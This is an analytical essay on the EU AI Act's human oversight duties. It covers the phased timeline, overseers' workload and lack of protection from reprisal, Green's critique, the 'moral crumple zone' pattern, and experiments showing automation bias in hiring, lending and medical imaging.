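The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But national or EU law can exempt police and border authorities, whose mistakes can get someone arrested, on the grounds that a second check would be disproportionate.

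The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend use. The reporting duty would help developers learn about errors that checkers otherwise correct quietly. But the duty to suspend belongs to the deployer, so an overseer who wants to take a system out of service must first persuade the managers.

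### Which duties apply on 6 December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, points out that the regulation did not suspend duties that already applied.

| Duty | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
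| Bans on certain uses of AI | Apply, with new bans on sexual deepfakes since 2 December |
| Measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | Apply, in a weaker form since July |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | Apply |
| Transparency rules, such as marking AI-generated content | Generally apply since August |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Start on 2 December 2027 |
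| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | Start on 2 August 2028 |

For now, the Act gives an overseer little more than a claim to some training. Even that claim is weaker than before, because an employer must take measures to support its staff in learning about AI but no longer has to ensure that they reach any particular level of knowledge.

Many older systems will be exempt from the oversight duty for longer. If a system is already on the market when the rules start, they will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could keep using an unchanged hiring tool indefinitely. A minor fix presumably would not count as a significant change, but a thorough rebuild might, so the exemption gives companies a small reason to avoid rebuilding a faulty system.

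### Rank, time and protection from reprisal

Neither article specifies the overseer's rank, how many cases one person may handle or how long a case should take. Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A bank could give the job to a junior employee who has to clear 400 applications in an eight-hour day. She would have the power to override any recommendation, but 72 seconds per application would not be enough time to find out which ones were wrong.

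A court might decide that she lacked the "necessary support". The general wording is also reasonable, since a doctor needs longer to check a scan than a clerk needs to check a small loan. Until courts or regulators interpret it, though, deployers will decide what it means. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

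The two articles do not protect an overseer from reprisal either. Whistleblowing law may help someone who reports a breach of the Act, but an overseer who annoys a manager by overriding too many recommendations has not reported one. The EU's earlier General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, does bar an employer from dismissing or penalising its data protection officer for doing the job. American bank regulators' idea of effective challenge also included the checker's incentives, which the two articles do not address.

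Even an overseer with plenty of time may struggle to say what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, discusses a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which in this example is low enough to signal unfairness by the provider's standard. But inviting one more woman would close the gap, so this is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the system. Often the overseer or the overseer's supervisor will have to decide whether to treat the result as unfair. If the supervisor decides, the overseer has little real power to override the system.

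### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that rules like these can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of the three approaches requires.

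Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to evade. The GDPR's restriction already applies, but an agency can avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

Green argues that giving people real discretion doesn't solve the problem because they use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. When American judges overrode algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, they often did so to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

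Under the policies, "meaningful" oversight generally means that overseers understand the algorithm and avoid depending on it. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and research showing that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green then argues that oversight rules legitimise faulty systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court still let judges use COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of the concerns. Green thinks that if the court did not trust the software, it should have kept COMPAS out of sentencing until the software improved. He argues more generally that officials should repair or stop using any algorithm they think needs frequent overrides.

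*Loomis* is good evidence that the promise of human judgement can get a doubtful system approved, but it does not show that Wisconsin would otherwise have repaired or abandoned COMPAS. Most of Green's evidence also comes from people, such as judges and police officers, who used an algorithm to make their own decisions. He defines oversight as judgement when a particular decision is made, which leaves out a specialist who looks through a month's results for patterns. Overseers under the AI Act are supposed to monitor the system as well as rule on single cases.

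### When the nearest person takes the blame

Green adds that these rules shift responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who operate it. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The software's makers and the police chief blamed the investigators, two of whom were disciplined, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

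Elish, who also studied the Sepsis Watch nurses at Duke, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. After Three Mile Island, for instance, early headlines attributed the accident to human error, and the control room's poor design got much less attention.

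Her most relevant case for AI checkers is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and running it disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged Uber. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking down, possibly at her phone, but Uber had also given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly.

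Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software fault caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give patients massive overdoses while showing technicians that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public almost two years after the first. By then, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that moral crumple zones usually form right after a well-publicised accident.

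The AI Act's fines fall on organisations such as providers and deployers, but an employer can still discipline the overseer. Records could help the overseer show what the system displayed at the time. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. In a case that took as long to come to light as the Therac-25, a deployer that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence before anyone asked for it.

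### Experiments with hiring, loans and scans

Researchers at the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act, have produced some of the evidence most awkward for it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others saw recommendations from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

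Participants followed the generic model as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, but those who saw the generic model's advice favoured men. The advice reversed the bias even though its influence was fairly weak. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

The experiment gave participants little reason to resist the generic model, which was more accurate (about 91% against 85%). They earned more if the people they chose performed well, and they were not paid to prevent discrimination. A dedicated overseer might have prevented more of it, but many employers would probably create the same incentives.

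Thirteen participants later joined interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right. EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

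HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a 2025 University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so accuracy and fairness did not conflict. Names and affiliations signalled the candidates' race. Participants' choices came to mirror the AI's bias, and one countermeasure reduced that bias by 13%.

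In medicine, researchers can count mistakes more directly because each scan has a correct diagnosis. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper about Article 14, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when assisted by an AI.

That figure doesn't show that the AI made the clinicians worse. In an invented example, suppose they would have made 20 errors in 100 scans on their own but made 11 with the AI, five of them because they trusted it too much. The AI would have nearly halved their errors, but almost half of the remaining errors would be the kind an overseer is there to prevent.

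### Faults that nobody could have fixed first

An overseer who is mediocre on average can still be worth employing if they catch some errors that no developer foresaw. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. The Dutch intelligence officer who knew that the police had arrested a burglar on Monday had information that the model lacked. *Better together*, a 2025 article on fairness in the AI Act, notes that overseers are expected under Article 14 to understand and respond to anomalies, potentially including unfair results. Developers cannot list all such anomalies in advance.

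The AI Act also allows for known faults that nobody can repair in time. Oversight is meant to reduce risks, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. On paper, this makes the overseer a second layer of protection. The wording covers risks that persist because nobody knows how to remove them as well as those that persist because the provider would rather not pay to remove them.

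Green also claims that even perfect oversight would do harm, because it would make unjust uses of algorithms harder to oppose. But the same objection would apply to repairing the algorithm, which would also make those uses harder to oppose. It is a good argument for banning some uses, as the Act does, but not for leaving a permitted system unchecked.

### Testing the overseers

Green does not want governments to run algorithms unsupervised. He proposes that an agency first publish a report justifying its use of an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The report would consider whether the use is acceptable, how much individual judgement the decision needs and how much the algorithm can be trusted. If the algorithm is reliable and little judgement is needed, the agency could mostly automate the decision. If the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgement, people should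 decide alone. In cases between these, the agency could use the algorithm only if experiments showed that it improved people's decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

The experiments would start with laypeople, who are cheaper to recruit, and move on to the staff who would use the algorithm. Tests like these could have revealed the problem that Gaudeul and colleagues found before it harmed any real applicant. They would be worse at showing whether an overseer will object when a manager is waiting for the file. Green's plan also covers only governments, while many of the AI Act's deployers will be private companies.

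Regulators could test oversight under the AI Act too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the bank has named an overseer and that the stop button exists, but only a trial can show whether the overseer notices a wrong recommendation.

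Employers could run small trials by slipping known errors into the overseer's normal work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including such cases in training, and adds that overriding the system should not harm the careers of staff whose employer measures how many cases they clear. Short tests are imprecise. An overseer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, it narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. Because someone has to think of the planted errors in advance, they also can't measure how well the overseer would catch unforeseen ones.

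It would probably be better for overseers to alternate between checking the system and doing the same work without it than to rotate out of the role. A loan officer who assesses some applications unaided each week would keep the skill needed to disagree with the software, and might find the job more bearable. Employers could use rotation to keep overseers from spending months watching correct results or becoming too friendly with the team. But the radiation officers at Eastern owed much of their influence to long familiarity with the laboratories, and the Army moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became expert.

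### How to recognise substitution

Article 26 will require every deployer of a high-risk system to have an overseer, so evidence that an overseer is substituting for a repair will have to come from the deployer's records. The records would point to substitution if the overseer had reported the same fault for a year and managers had rejected an affordable fix from the provider because a person was already checking. An old fault and a long-serving overseer would not be enough, because an interim post can outlast its original purpose without delaying repairs, as it did for engineers in US nuclear control rooms.

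With a sensible second layer, each known fault would have either someone responsible for fixing it by a set date or a documented reason why nobody could. The overseer's reports would reach the developers. The deployer would know from tests what share of errors the overseer caught, and would suspend the system if that share was too low for the harm at stake.

Researchers could test whether companies use overseers as a substitute for repairing faults by comparing how long faults stay open across many companies. Some faults produce errors that an overseer can catch, while others produce errors that no human sees in time. If companies take much longer to repair the first kind, even when the faults are equally serious and cost the same to fix, they may be relying on overseers instead. Some delay would be reasonable, because a fault does less damage when someone catches most of its errors, so the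 comparison would have to count the harm from errors the overseer misses.

Researchers could also use the AI Act's staggered start to test whether assigning overseers slows repairs. From December 2027 until August 2028, Articles 14 and 26 will apply to hiring software but not to AI in medical devices, so researchers could compare how repair speed changes in the two industries. However, the industries differ in many ways, and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems start on the same dates. If those requirements speed up repairs while the overseers slow them down, the two effects could cancel out.
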